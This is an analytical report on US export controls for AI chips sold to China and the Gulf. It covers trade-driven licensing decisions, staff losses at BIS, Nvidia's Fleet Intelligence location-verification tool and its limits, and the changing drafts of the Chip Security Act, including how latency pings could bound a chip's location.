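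Lutnick openly linked the H20 reversal to the trade deal, telling reporters in July 2025, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Later that month, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to him objecting to the use of chip controls as trade leverage, arguing that the controls' legal purpose is to serve national security and foreign policy. An official's public explanation isn't always the real one, but Lutnick's fits the dates well, since the reversal came about a month after the London truce.

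Trade bargaining is a weaker explanation for the H200 approval. Beijing responded by discouraging its companies from buying the chip, which would have been unlikely if it had bargained for the concession. Before the approval, Huang was already unsure whether China would accept the H200, telling reporters on 3 December 2025, "We have no clue." Trump may have meant the approval as a gesture of goodwill, but he seems to have got little from Xi in return.

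The clearest case of trade bargaining is the Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025. BIS keeps blacklists of foreign companies that cannot receive American goods without a licence, but a listed company could get around them by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The new rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. Stakes held by different listed companies would be added together, so a firm owned 30% by one and 25% by another would also be covered.

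China expanded its rare-earth controls days later and cited the Affiliates Rule as part of its justification. Career staff at BIS had warned Kessler, the bureau's head, that the rule would be hard to implement, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg in April 2026 for an article that TTNews republished as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Another person familiar with the bureau's work disputed this.

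Trump and Xi agreed a one-year truce at their October summit, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025. A year later, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS gave no policy reason in the notice and said it had not considered public comments on the rule. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce.

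China did the same with its own controls. On 9 November 2026 it extended its rare-earth waivers for two months while negotiating a broader trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Two weeks later it extended a separate suspension of controls on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

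The suspension probably has a limited effect on AI chips, because the 2023 licence requirement already covers Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they are. It matters more for chipmaking equipment and less advanced goods. But it shows that trade talks can lead the administration to suspend even a general rule, without any chief executive having to ask. BIS wrote the rule to close a known gap in its controls, and the administration traded it away within six weeks.

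### What happened to routine review

The president comes last in the licensing process, by law and long practice. BIS sends an application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials, then to a more senior committee, then to cabinet members and finally to the president. At each level, officials who know the technology must record their objections.

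In the H200 deal, by contrast, Trump first decided to allow the sales and agreed the payment with Huang, and BIS then wrote a rule to fit. BIS added conditions, but it could no longer advise against the sale. Coordination also suffered. According to a December 2025 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Trump approved the H200 hours after the Justice Department announced a crackdown on a network smuggling the same chips into China.

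The advisers who might have slowed such a decision had less influence than before. The Wire China (2025) reported that the administration had gutted the National Security Council, the White House staff that used to coordinate export controls. A former official compared this to building a nonproliferation regime "with no physicists".

BIS also lost many of its experts. In spring 2025 the administration pushed out Matthew Borman, who had been one of the most influential export control officials for decades. Across the bureau, staff fell by 101, or 19%, between 2024 and spring 2026, according to TTNews. The licensing and rule-writing division lost nearly a fifth of its 218 employees, including the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Ten of its 12 most senior posts changed hands, and an office that worked with allies on export controls had no staff left.

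Licensing also slowed. The Semiconductor Industry Association found that its members waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to export to allied countries, twice the 38-day average for all BIS licences in fiscal 2023. The two figures cover different kinds of exports, so the comparison is rough.

BIS also processed about 25% fewer licences in 2025 than in the year before. A person familiar with its work blamed a 15% fall in applications and a 43-day government shutdown. Taken together, these could account for the whole drop:

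0.85 × (1 − 43/365) ≈ 0.75

This may count some of the fall twice, since companies probably sent in fewer applications during the shutdown. The shutdown began in October, so it can't explain why licences took so long in the first half of the year. A more likely cause is that licensing officers were told to suspend all processing shortly after Trump took office. The pause was still in effect in March 2025.

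Kessler's way of working may have added to the delays. Several people told Bloomberg that he insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, although BIS handles more than a hundred a day and his predecessors rarely got involved in individual cases. When companies complained about delays, he reportedly told them to call him to get a licence approved. Under the regulations, the head of BIS also decides appeals, so Kessler would rule on any appeal against his own decision to block a licence.

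This arrangement favours companies whose executives can reach senior officials directly, as Huang clearly could. When asked in September 2025 whether the H20 licences were coming, he said only that Lutnick "was all over it", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). A small maker of sensors or sonar has no such access and waits in the queue.

The administration says the closer control is deliberate. A White House spokesman told Bloomberg the government would no longer "lackadaisically" rubber-stamp important decisions. He had a point, since BIS denied only 2% of nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023. Nazak Nikakhtar, who performed the duties of Kessler's post in Trump's first term, praised him for replacing Biden's country caps with confidential conditions for each case, as in the Gulf deals. But reviewing more applications closely takes more experts, and BIS had fewer. Most of the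 new money in its 2026 budget was for enforcement. For fiscal 2027, the Commerce Department requested 290 more enforcement agents, who Lutnick said would bring in revenue through fines, according to Roll Call.

Enforcement staff also had difficulties with senior officials. Dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, and frustrated Commerce investigators began taking cases to the FBI, according to Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), which quotes a CBS News report based on insiders' accounts. Lutnick called the report "fake news".

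Even the president's decisions were not always carried out. Six unnamed sources told Caputo and Curi that Trump had approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, August and November 2026, and that Lutnick and Kessler had stalled each time. The last approval came on 5 November. BIS filed its extension of the Affiliates Rule suspension at 4:15 that afternoon, and Lutnick and several other senior officials went to the Oval Office at about five o'clock.

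Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Rubio and Greer wanted the curbs. Lutnick warned that the curbs would "start a trade war with China". Trump called Elon Musk, who supported them, and then told the group to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back", but six days later nothing had happened. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick earlier that day and did not immediately comment on the other allegations.

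If this account is right, Trump sided against Nvidia's commercial interests only four weeks after presenting Huang with the National Medal of Science, an event pictured in Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026). He first consulted another chief executive, Musk, whose company xAI competes with Nvidia's other customers for the same chips, so Musk had a commercial interest too. No public evidence indicates that Huang asked Lutnick to delay the crackdown, and Lutnick gave trade as his reason.

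In March 2026 Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks asked Lutnick to pause Nvidia's licences for China and Southeast Asia. They wrote that BIS could no longer rely on "assurances from executives who have a financial stake in the outcome", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026). A working review process would give officials other ways to check those assurances, including technical conditions on the chips. But writing and testing such conditions requires staff, and by spring 2026 at least 15 licensing officers and several senior advisers and engineers had left BIS.

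## Can a chip deal carry a technical requirement?

A deal can carry a technical requirement, because BIS can approve a chip sale on the condition that the seller or the buyer runs a security function. But none of the published terms for the China or Gulf sales require anyone to check where the chips are, and the Trump administration's own plan only proposed exploring the idea. The closest thing to a requirement so far is a company policy. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make some foreign cloud companies use its tracking software.

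### How a licence condition would work

Suppose a cloud company in Saudi Arabia wants 10,000 Blackwell chips. BIS could build a location check into the sale like this:

1. The exporter applies for a licence and names the buyer, the chips and the data centre.
2. BIS and the other agencies approve the sale on the condition that the chips answer location checks and that the buyer reports any chip that stops answering.
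3. The exporter sends the condition to the buyer in writing. The export regulations require this for any party that a condition covers, and the licence can also require the buyer to acknowledge it.
4. The exporter switches the function on before shipping and gives BIS the chips' serial numbers.
5. The buyer keeps the function running, and BIS compares the location reports with the serial numbers.
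6. If chips go silent, BIS can send an inspector, suspend the licence and hold back the rest of the order.

BIS can easily check the seller's part by asking for proof before export, but the buyer's part is harder to check because it lasts for years and takes place in a building that American officials rarely see.

If an exporter breaks a condition, BIS can fine it up to twice the value of the transaction, even for an honest mistake. The fine for a $1 billion shipment could reach $2 billion. A foreign buyer is harder to fine, but BIS can deny it more chips.

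The United States has attached security terms to a computer export before. In the late 1980s it let India buy a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, but limited who could use the machine and for what. India got a weaker model than it had wanted.

| | Licence condition | General rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The chips and companies on one licence | Every exporter of the chips it covers |
| Publicity | Usually confidential | Published in full |
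| Durability | Usually up to four years; BIS can change or revoke the licence without notice | Until BIS amends it or stops enforcing it |
| Enforcement | BIS can hold back the next shipment | BIS has to police the whole market |

The most important difference is probably which sales are covered. A licence condition can only cover sales that need a licence, and sales to many countries don't need one now that BIS has dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement. A condition also stops applying to future sales when BIS exempts the buyer, as it did for the Emirati company G42 in July 2026.

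The number of chips covered also affects what BIS can ask for. A chipmaker will readily switch on an existing function for one customer, but it is unlikely to redesign a chip for an order of 10,000. A rule that covered millions of chips could justify new hardware.

BIS can also combine the two by publishing a condition that every applicant for a certain kind of licence must meet. It did this with the laboratory test for H200s bound for China, and it could have added a location check to the same rule.

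### What the administration proposed

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, recommends that the Commerce Department, the White House science office and the National Security Council work with industry to explore location verification for advanced AI chips. The stated aim is to ensure that the chips are not in "countries of concern". The plan also recommends closer work with the intelligence agencies to find where smugglers divert chips, and more checks on buyers in high-risk countries where BIS has no officer.

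The plan commits only to "explore" the idea and sets no deadline, but it put the White House on record as interested two months after the Chip Security Act was introduced.

That August, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office and helped write the plan, told Bloomberg that officials were discussing software or physical changes to the chips that would allow better location tracking. He had not personally raised these changes with Nvidia or AMD.

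Other officials seemed to see less need for the technology. In June 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, pointed out that AI chips sit in server racks that weigh two tons, and said someone could simply visit a data centre and count them. That is a reasonable way to check a large, known data centre, but it helps less when the chips have gone to an unknown one or when BIS has nobody to send.

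On the day it published the plan, the White House created the American AI Exports Program by executive order. Groups of companies can propose "full-stack" packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for sale abroad, and the government supports the packages it chooses with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The programme would be a convenient place for a technical requirement, because companies want this support and Commerce chooses among them. The order asks for measures to secure the AI models and systems in each package and requires compliance with export controls, but it doesn't require chips that can verify their location. Commerce also assigned the International Trade Administration, whose job is to promote exports, rather than BIS to seek public comments.

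### What the administration carried out

Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers, sometimes in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. The trackers can help investigators build a case against a smuggler, but they are separate from the chips, so a buyer who finds one can throw it away.

BIS has had several chances to require more, but it published no location-check requirement for the H20, the H200 or the exempted Emirati buyers. The secret terms of the Gulf licences may include one. BIS sent a rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House in February 2026, but it does not seem to have produced a published location requirement either.

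The plan's idea has therefore advanced mainly through companies. G42 announced its tracking pilot, and Nvidia developed Fleet Intelligence.

### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location verification software and had been demonstrating it privately. The next day, Nvidia publicly described the tool as an optional service that customers would install themselves. It later released the software free to data-centre customers generally.

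Most of the tool is for maintenance. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects data on the chips' power use, temperature, workload and errors, and sends it to a website where the customer can see all its machines. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that outsiders can inspect it, and emphasised at the launch that the agent cannot change how a chip works.

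The tool checks a chip's identity through attestation, which Nvidia first developed for customers who wanted proof that nobody had tampered with their machines. The chip measures its own firmware and settings, then signs the results with a digital certificate that traces back to Nvidia. The agent sends the signed results to an Nvidia server, which compares them with the values Nvidia expects and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer asks. A pass is good evidence that a real, unmodified Nvidia chip produced the results.

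Location must be verified separately, because a chip can pass an authenticity check whether it is in Singapore or Shenzhen. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports that an Nvidia official told Reuters the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet-based location services. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the same basic method.

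The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Twenty miles is about 32 kilometres. At 200 kilometres per millisecond, a signal covers that distance and back in:

2 × 32 ÷ 200 ≈ 0.32 milliseconds

To locate a chip to within 20 miles, the timing measurement has to be right to within a third of a millisecond, and a roundabout cable route or a busy router can easily add more delay than that. An accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to show whether a chip is in the building named on a licence or in another one across town.

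The customer also supplies some of the location data. Fleet Intelligence groups machines into "compute zones", which Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* defines as machines in similar locations, such as a data centre or a country. Nvidia's *Usage* explains that the operator can type in the zone's name when registering a server, so nothing obvious stops a company in Shenzhen from typing "Singapore". The release notes, Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, mention separate fields for a location and for a zone's location, but do not explain how Nvidia fills them in or what happens if they conflict. An auditor would need to know which field came from a measurement.

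Customers can also get an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature prevents a customer from editing the report before giving it to BIS, but it does not make the underlying data more accurate. Nvidia had to fix a bug that gave some GB200 chips duplicate serial numbers in the inventory, which is a much more serious problem for an audit than for maintenance.

### From optional to required

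Nvidia says its November 2026 policy will require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia did not define the term in its announcement or, as Voltgrid News noted, give a start date.

The requirement fixes the original tool's most obvious weakness, which was that using it was optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out in 2025 that an optional service might do little to stop smugglers, since a company that plans to resell its chips to China will not volunteer to be tracked. A neocloud that refuses can now presumably lose its supply of chips. Complying costs little because the software is free, although Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool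 To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expected the wider compliance programme to affect Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore in particular.

The policy is still a company promise. Nvidia can narrow it, delay it or make exceptions for good customers, and BIS could not punish Nvidia for doing so unless BIS had written the same duty into a licence or rule. BIS does not seem to have published any rule on how it would use the reports in an audit.

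### What Fleet Intelligence cannot detect

The tool cannot find a chip that nobody has registered. Nvidia said in November that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That equals about 5% of the H200s Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, on CNAS's estimate, and the H200 is only one model. A shell company that buys a few racks and claims to be an ordinary business would also fall outside a policy for neoclouds.

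Registered chips can also disappear from the system, because the operator can stop the agent or remove a server with a single command. The software records when each machine last reported, so an auditor could notice, for example, that 500 chips stopped reporting in March. But a theft, a power failure and a routine upgrade can all look the same remotely, so somebody would have to visit the site to find out what happened. Nvidia says that it will continue to check chips at customers' sites.

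An operator that wants to cheat may also be able to keep its chips online from the wrong place. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, an expired draft for an internet standard, warns that location based on internet addresses is easy to fake with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another country. Measuring how long a chip takes to reply makes faking its location harder. A message from Singapore to Shenzhen and back takes at least 26 milliseconds, so a reply from Shenzhen would look suspicious if a server in Singapore expected it within one millisecond. But a relay in Singapore could send the quick reply itself unless the chip has to sign it. Nvidia has not made clear whether Fleet Intelligence ties the signature to the timing, and its technical description of the agent, *Architecture*, includes no step that measures location.

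The identity check also does not work on the chips in the China deals. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on Blackwell and newer chips. The H20 and H200 belong to the older Hopper generation, which the tool can monitor but not authenticate. If BIS wanted a reliable location condition on H200 sales, Nvidia would first have to extend attestation to Hopper chips. The company told Reuters in 2025 that it was looking at options for older chips.

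The tool also does not reveal remote access by a barred customer, because the agent can show that a chip is busy but not who has rented it or what they are computing. If Nvidia did learn that a chip was in the wrong country, it could not use the tool to switch the chip off.

### The backdoor dispute

China objected to chip tracking before Nvidia had announced any. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way around a device's normal security. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology to track chips and shut them down. It published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

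Nvidia answered within a week. It wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American scheme for encrypted telephones that let the government listen in. The scheme failed after researchers found flaws in it.

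Nvidia was arguing against kill switches and secret access, and a location check does not have to involve either. A function that customers install themselves, with published code, is hardly secret. Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could add a location check without weakening its chips' security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports location verification, argues that the check needs only a software update, because modern chips can already prove their configuration to an outside party.

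This reply addresses the engineering complaint better than the political one. A Chinese company might accept that the software does what Nvidia claims and still not want American officials to know where its chips are. It might also worry that a later update could add other functions. Chinese officials warned Nvidia against tracking features as well as backdoors, according to Vietnam Star, so openness alone would probably not have satisfied them.

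The dispute came at a bad time for the H20 deal. The administration had promised the licences but had not yet issued any when the Chinese regulator cited the proposed tracking as a reason to question the chip.

Tracking does not account for all of the poor H20 sales that followed. China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, and the Financial Times reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remark about keeping Chinese developers "addicted" had offended senior officials in Beijing. The backdoor allegation may have been partly an excuse, but if Beijing could use a mere proposal this way, a tracking function in the chip itself would have given it a better excuse.

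Given this, Nvidia's cautious launch of the tool in December 2025 makes sense. The tool was optional and came first to Blackwell chips, which Nvidia could not sell to China. Nvidia also repeated in the announcement that its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Trump had approved H200 sales to China that same week.

The Gulf companies have not objected in the same way, and G42 advertised its tracking plan. A location check is also more useful in the UAE or Malaysia, where it could reveal that a chip has been moved to China. If the United States has already agreed to sell a chip to a company in China, a check can only reveal that the chip has moved to the wrong site within the country. The condition may therefore be most useful with the buyers most likely to accept it, although any who planned to divert chips would have reason to refuse.

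### The argument that deals leave room

One argument that a chip deal can carry a technical requirement is that buyers badly want American chips, so the government can ask for something in return. Within hours of the AI Diffusion Rule's release, Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) suggested that Trump might like to use licences to bargain with middle-tier countries. By this reasoning, officials can bargain for location reports just as they can for factories and investment.

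Verification could also make officials willing to sell more chips. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, similarly proposed that security functions in chips could let the government replace broad bans with narrower, more flexible export controls. Under such a policy, a company in a risky country might get 50,000 chips with location checks instead of 5,000 without them.

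Some buyers might even want the function. An analyst quoted by Vietnam Star suggested that companies under export restrictions could reassure regulators and investors by using Fleet Intelligence to prove that their chips had stayed in approved places. A deal also lets the government try the technology on one willing buyer before it imposes a requirement on the whole industry, so BIS would lose very little if the location reports turned out to be useless.

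A technical condition is vulnerable in a chip deal because it has to compete with the other demands. An official who asks for location checks, a $1 trillion investment pledge and help against Iran may have to give one of them up. Location checks place little burden on an honest buyer, so they should be easy to get, but they have no obvious advocate in a negotiation run by people who want to announce investments.

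### The argument that deals displace requirements

Critics argue that the payments give the government a reason to keep approving sales. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, asked in the Financial Times whether Washington would next let Lockheed Martin sell F-35 fighter jets to China for a 15% commission. The same incentive could lead officials to avoid any chip security requirement that might prevent a sale.

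The sums involved give this argument only modest support. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its best quarter under the policy. If Beijing had refused them because of a tracking condition, the US government would have lost at most:

0.25 × $2.4 billion = $600 million

That is a trivial amount for the federal government. The political incentive is probably stronger than the financial one, because a president who has announced a sale looks foolish if the buyer then refuses the chips.

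A second argument for displacement is that each deal encourages another exception, as CNAS feared the H200 deal would for Blackwell. Something similar has happened with security terms in the Gulf, where G42 went from needing a licence with conditions to needing no licence in eight months. Other countries can now ask for the same treatment.

Companies may also refuse to design hardware around terms that could soon change. The administration reversed itself on the H20 in about three months, far less time than it takes to design a chip. A manufacturer would be unwise to spend years developing a feature such as a tamper-proof casing at the request of a single negotiator.

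But this objection is weaker for some security functions than for others. Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence without a legal mandate, largely from attestation technology it already sold for other reasons. Deals could probably support more software of this kind. New hardware that ordinary customers don't want, such as circuits for checking what a chip has been used to compute, is much more likely to need a lasting, general rule.

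### What evidence would count

Displacement means that officials would have imposed a requirement if they had not been making deals. The absence of a public location requirement is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the Biden administration did not require a security function in the chip either, even though its Diffusion Rule was very general. The best evidence would be a record of officials dropping a location check to close a sale, or shelving a draft rule because a buyer's government objected. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule during trade talks with China is roughly this kind of evidence, but that rule was about who owned the buyer, not about the chips.

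The most convincing evidence that a chip deal can carry a technical requirement would be a licence with a published technical condition, followed by a case in which BIS withheld chips because the buyer had broken that condition. It would also help if a buyer got more chips, or got them sooner, because it had accepted verification. G42's pilot does not show this yet. The company announced the pilot after BIS had approved its first chips, and BIS did not make the July exemption depend on it.

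Secrecy makes both claims hard to test. An easier test will come in April 2027, when G42's exemption expires. BIS could make verified location reports a published condition of renewal. G42 has already promised to collect these reports, so it would have little reason to refuse.

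## What would the Chip Security Act require, and why has it not become law?

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some way of checking whether exported AI chips have ended up in China or another embargoed country. The original bill of May 2025 gave the department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced chip leaving the United States. The version its sponsor offered in June 2026 begins with a study, accepts inspections or written attestations instead of tracking, and lets the department waive the requirements. No version requires a physical change to a chip.

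The Chip Security Act has not become law mainly because it failed to get into the annual defence bill, its best route to passage, in 2025. By 5 December 2026, the last senator whose approval negotiators needed had agreed to include it in that year's defence bill, but Congress had not yet released or passed the final text.

### How the text changed

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, the day Trump announced the chip agreement with the United Arab Emirates. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have directed the Commerce Secretary to require exporters to have advanced chips "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification". Licence holders would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they got credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

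In the bill's second stage, Commerce would have had a year to study stronger functions, including workload verification and ways to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips, which could mean slowing or disabling them. If the Secretary found any of these functions appropriate, Commerce would have had two more years to require them.

Two months later, a new draft dropped much of this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, contains both the old and new wording. It extends the deadline from 180 days to one year and changes "outfitted with" to "secured by". The second edit matters because a locked room and a visiting inspector can secure a chip without adding anything to it.

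The July draft also lists what would count as a mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic certifications by an American-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips;
- pings from a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce considers reliable enough.

The drafters removed the studies of workload verification and of altering smuggled chips. They added incentives for better security, such as faster licensing.

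Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), an August discussion draft for that year's defence bill, was similar but clearly unfinished. It still had a bracketed question about what record companies would have to keep, and the report on the follow-up study was due a year before the study itself.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version replaced the requirement to verify a chip's location with a requirement to verify whether someone had illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern", according to the text that Rehman quotes. The mechanism might therefore not have to detect a buyer moving chips from a licensed site in Malaysia to an unlicensed one in Thailand. The committee's version also made stronger requirements in the second stage optional.

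But the committee's reporting duty was stricter than the one in the original May 2025 bill. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern. The original required them to report only credible information that something was wrong, so they might not have had to report a chip that stopped responding.

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June for the next defence bill, would have Commerce study security mechanisms before requiring any. The study would begin on the day of enactment and cover possible mechanisms, their costs and incentives for industry to adopt them. Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. The duty to secure chips would apply only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in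 Commerce's report. The law would therefore require no more than annual inventories if that were the strongest measure Commerce recommended.

| | May 2025 | July and August 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main duty | 180 days | one year | one year | one year, after a study |
| What the mechanism must check | location | location | diversion to a destination of concern | diversion to a destination of concern, as far as Commerce's report recommends |
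| Audits named as sufficient | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Reports to BIS | required if there is credible information of a problem | required if there is credible information of a problem | required when a check fails | optional |
| Stronger functions later | compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | compulsory if Commerce identifies suitable ones | optional | optional |

The June amendment would also let Commerce waive any of the requirements. The Secretary would first have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that existing powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. Commerce would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. These conditions are fairly strict as written, but Commerce would both do the analysis and use the waiver.

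Another provision, which would suit an administration that likes deals, would let Commerce require different mechanisms for different regions and parties, depending on the risk of diversion and on foreign policy. For example, Commerce could ask for pings from a cloud company in Malaysia and only an annual attestation from Microsoft.

Every version of the bill with a published text would let Commerce check the location and ownership of any exported chip, keep a record of where each one is and who uses it, and demand the information it needs to do so. The June amendment extends the power to demand information from licence holders to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. Commerce would not have to keep the record, but Rehman argues that it should, partly because governments might later need such records to verify an international AI treaty.

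Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal background, also argues that the "periodic" inspections in the committee's version could be predictable, which would let a cheating operator move chips before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors deal with this problem by making some visits at random or at short notice. Rehman's criticism seems right, and Commerce could fix the problem by regulation without changing the bill.

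The other criticism concerns the deadlines. If Trump signed the June version in late December 2026, the final rule would be due in December 2027. Commerce would have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and until the end of 2030 to require them. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, which is plausible. But the one-year deadline was already in the July 2025 draft, and there is no public record of who asked for it.

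### Does any version require a change to the chip?

The May 2025 bill came closest to requiring new hardware, because each product needed location verification before export. But the bill counted software and firmware as mechanisms, so an update to existing chips would probably have been enough. New hardware would have become more likely in the second stage, if Commerce had decided to require workload verification or a way to disable stolen chips.

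The later drafts are more cautious. The July and August 2025 drafts include a clause providing that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a "hardware-based location verification mechanism", a kill switch or a geofencing mechanism, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The June 2026 amendment narrows the hardware part of the clause to location checks that need "physical changes to hardware". The new wording is probably more useful to supporters of tracking, because a ping that relies on a secret key already inside the chip might count as hardware-based but needs no physical change.

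The clause limits only what the Act directs Commerce to do, and the amendment does not change the department's other enforcement powers. A future administration could still try to require new security hardware under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

The Chip Security Act would therefore become a hardware mandate only if Commerce chose a mechanism that runs on the chip or in its software. Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor and a former particle physicist who has designed chips, wanted to go further. He told Reuters in early May 2025 that he was planning a bill to prevent exported chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed. No version of the Chip Security Act contains such a requirement.

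### How a ping limits where a chip can be

Most supporters of tracking have pings in mind. The method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light:

1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
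4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

The random number has to be new each time, or a smuggler could record a signed reply in Singapore and play it back after moving the chip. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay adds about 100 kilometres to the maximum distance. The chip is usually much closer than that maximum, because it takes time to sign the number and cables rarely run straight.

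A loose time limit is often enough. Suppose a data centre in Singapore should have 1,000 chips and BIS wants to confirm that none has gone to China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a signed reply within about 19 milliseconds shows that a chip is not in China. A landmark in the same city should get a reply in one or two milliseconds, which leaves plenty of room for delays.

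Verifying a chip's location is harder close to the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in China. Using several landmarks can help, because the chip must be inside the circle around each one, but every circle still depends on a fast connection.

Basing the limit on the speed of fibre also makes it slightly easier for honest buyers to meet. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a smuggler with a long chain of radio links could in theory answer faster than fibre allows. A cautious regulator could use that speed instead, which would lower the limit for ruling out Hainan from 19 milliseconds to about 13.

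### False alarms and cheating

A slow reply does not prove that a chip has moved, because the traffic may have taken a roundabout route or a firewall may have held it up. Delays can only make a chip look further away than it is, so the server can ping it many times and keep the fastest reply. One fast, correctly signed reply is enough to clear a chip of suspicion.

Repeated pings do not help with chips that are switched off, under repair or in data centres that their owners have cut off from the internet for security. Even a low rate of harmless failures adds up. If 1 honest chip in 1,000 failed its weekly check, a system covering 500,000 chips would produce:

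500,000 × 0.001 = 500 false alarms a week

Officials could dismiss many of these after a phone call. For the rest, somebody would have to visit the site.

A relay near the landmark cannot fake a quick reply as long as only the chip can sign the random number. But if the smuggler can copy the key, a cheap computer in Singapore can answer for a chip that is in China. The key therefore has to be inside the AI chip, in a part that the owner cannot read. If it were elsewhere in the server, the smuggler could leave the component holding it behind and ship the rest. Extracting a key from a well-protected chip usually takes laboratory equipment and has to be done separately for each chip. A design flaw that exposed keys to ordinary software would be much worse, because one attack could work on thousands of chips.

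The simplest way to cheat is to disconnect the chip from the internet and keep using it. The landmark would detect that the chip had stopped responding but not where it had gone, and no version of the Act would make the chip stop working, so the reporting duty is very important. The committee's version would require a company to tell BIS about the missing chip after a reasonable time for repairs. The June amendment would let Commerce decide whether to require that report.

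### What researchers and budget analysts found

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026, is probably the most detailed public assessment of ways to verify a chip's location. It compares methods by their accuracy and security, whether an outsider can verify the result, and whether officials can repeat the method. Pings and physical inspections did best. Pings were more robust than other ways of locating a device, and more robust than inventory software, video inspections or asking owners to mail chips in.

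The CSET researchers concluded that the United States could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Pings are more cost-effective than inspections, and the advantage grows as companies deploy more chips. But the researchers recommended using both, with inspectors following up leads from the pings. They also expected the system to make smuggling more expensive.

They think location verification could work, but they also wrote that it has "significant shortcomings" that limit its value and have received too little attention. This endorsement is weaker than the bill's supporters might like, but it still contradicts the claim that the idea is impractical.

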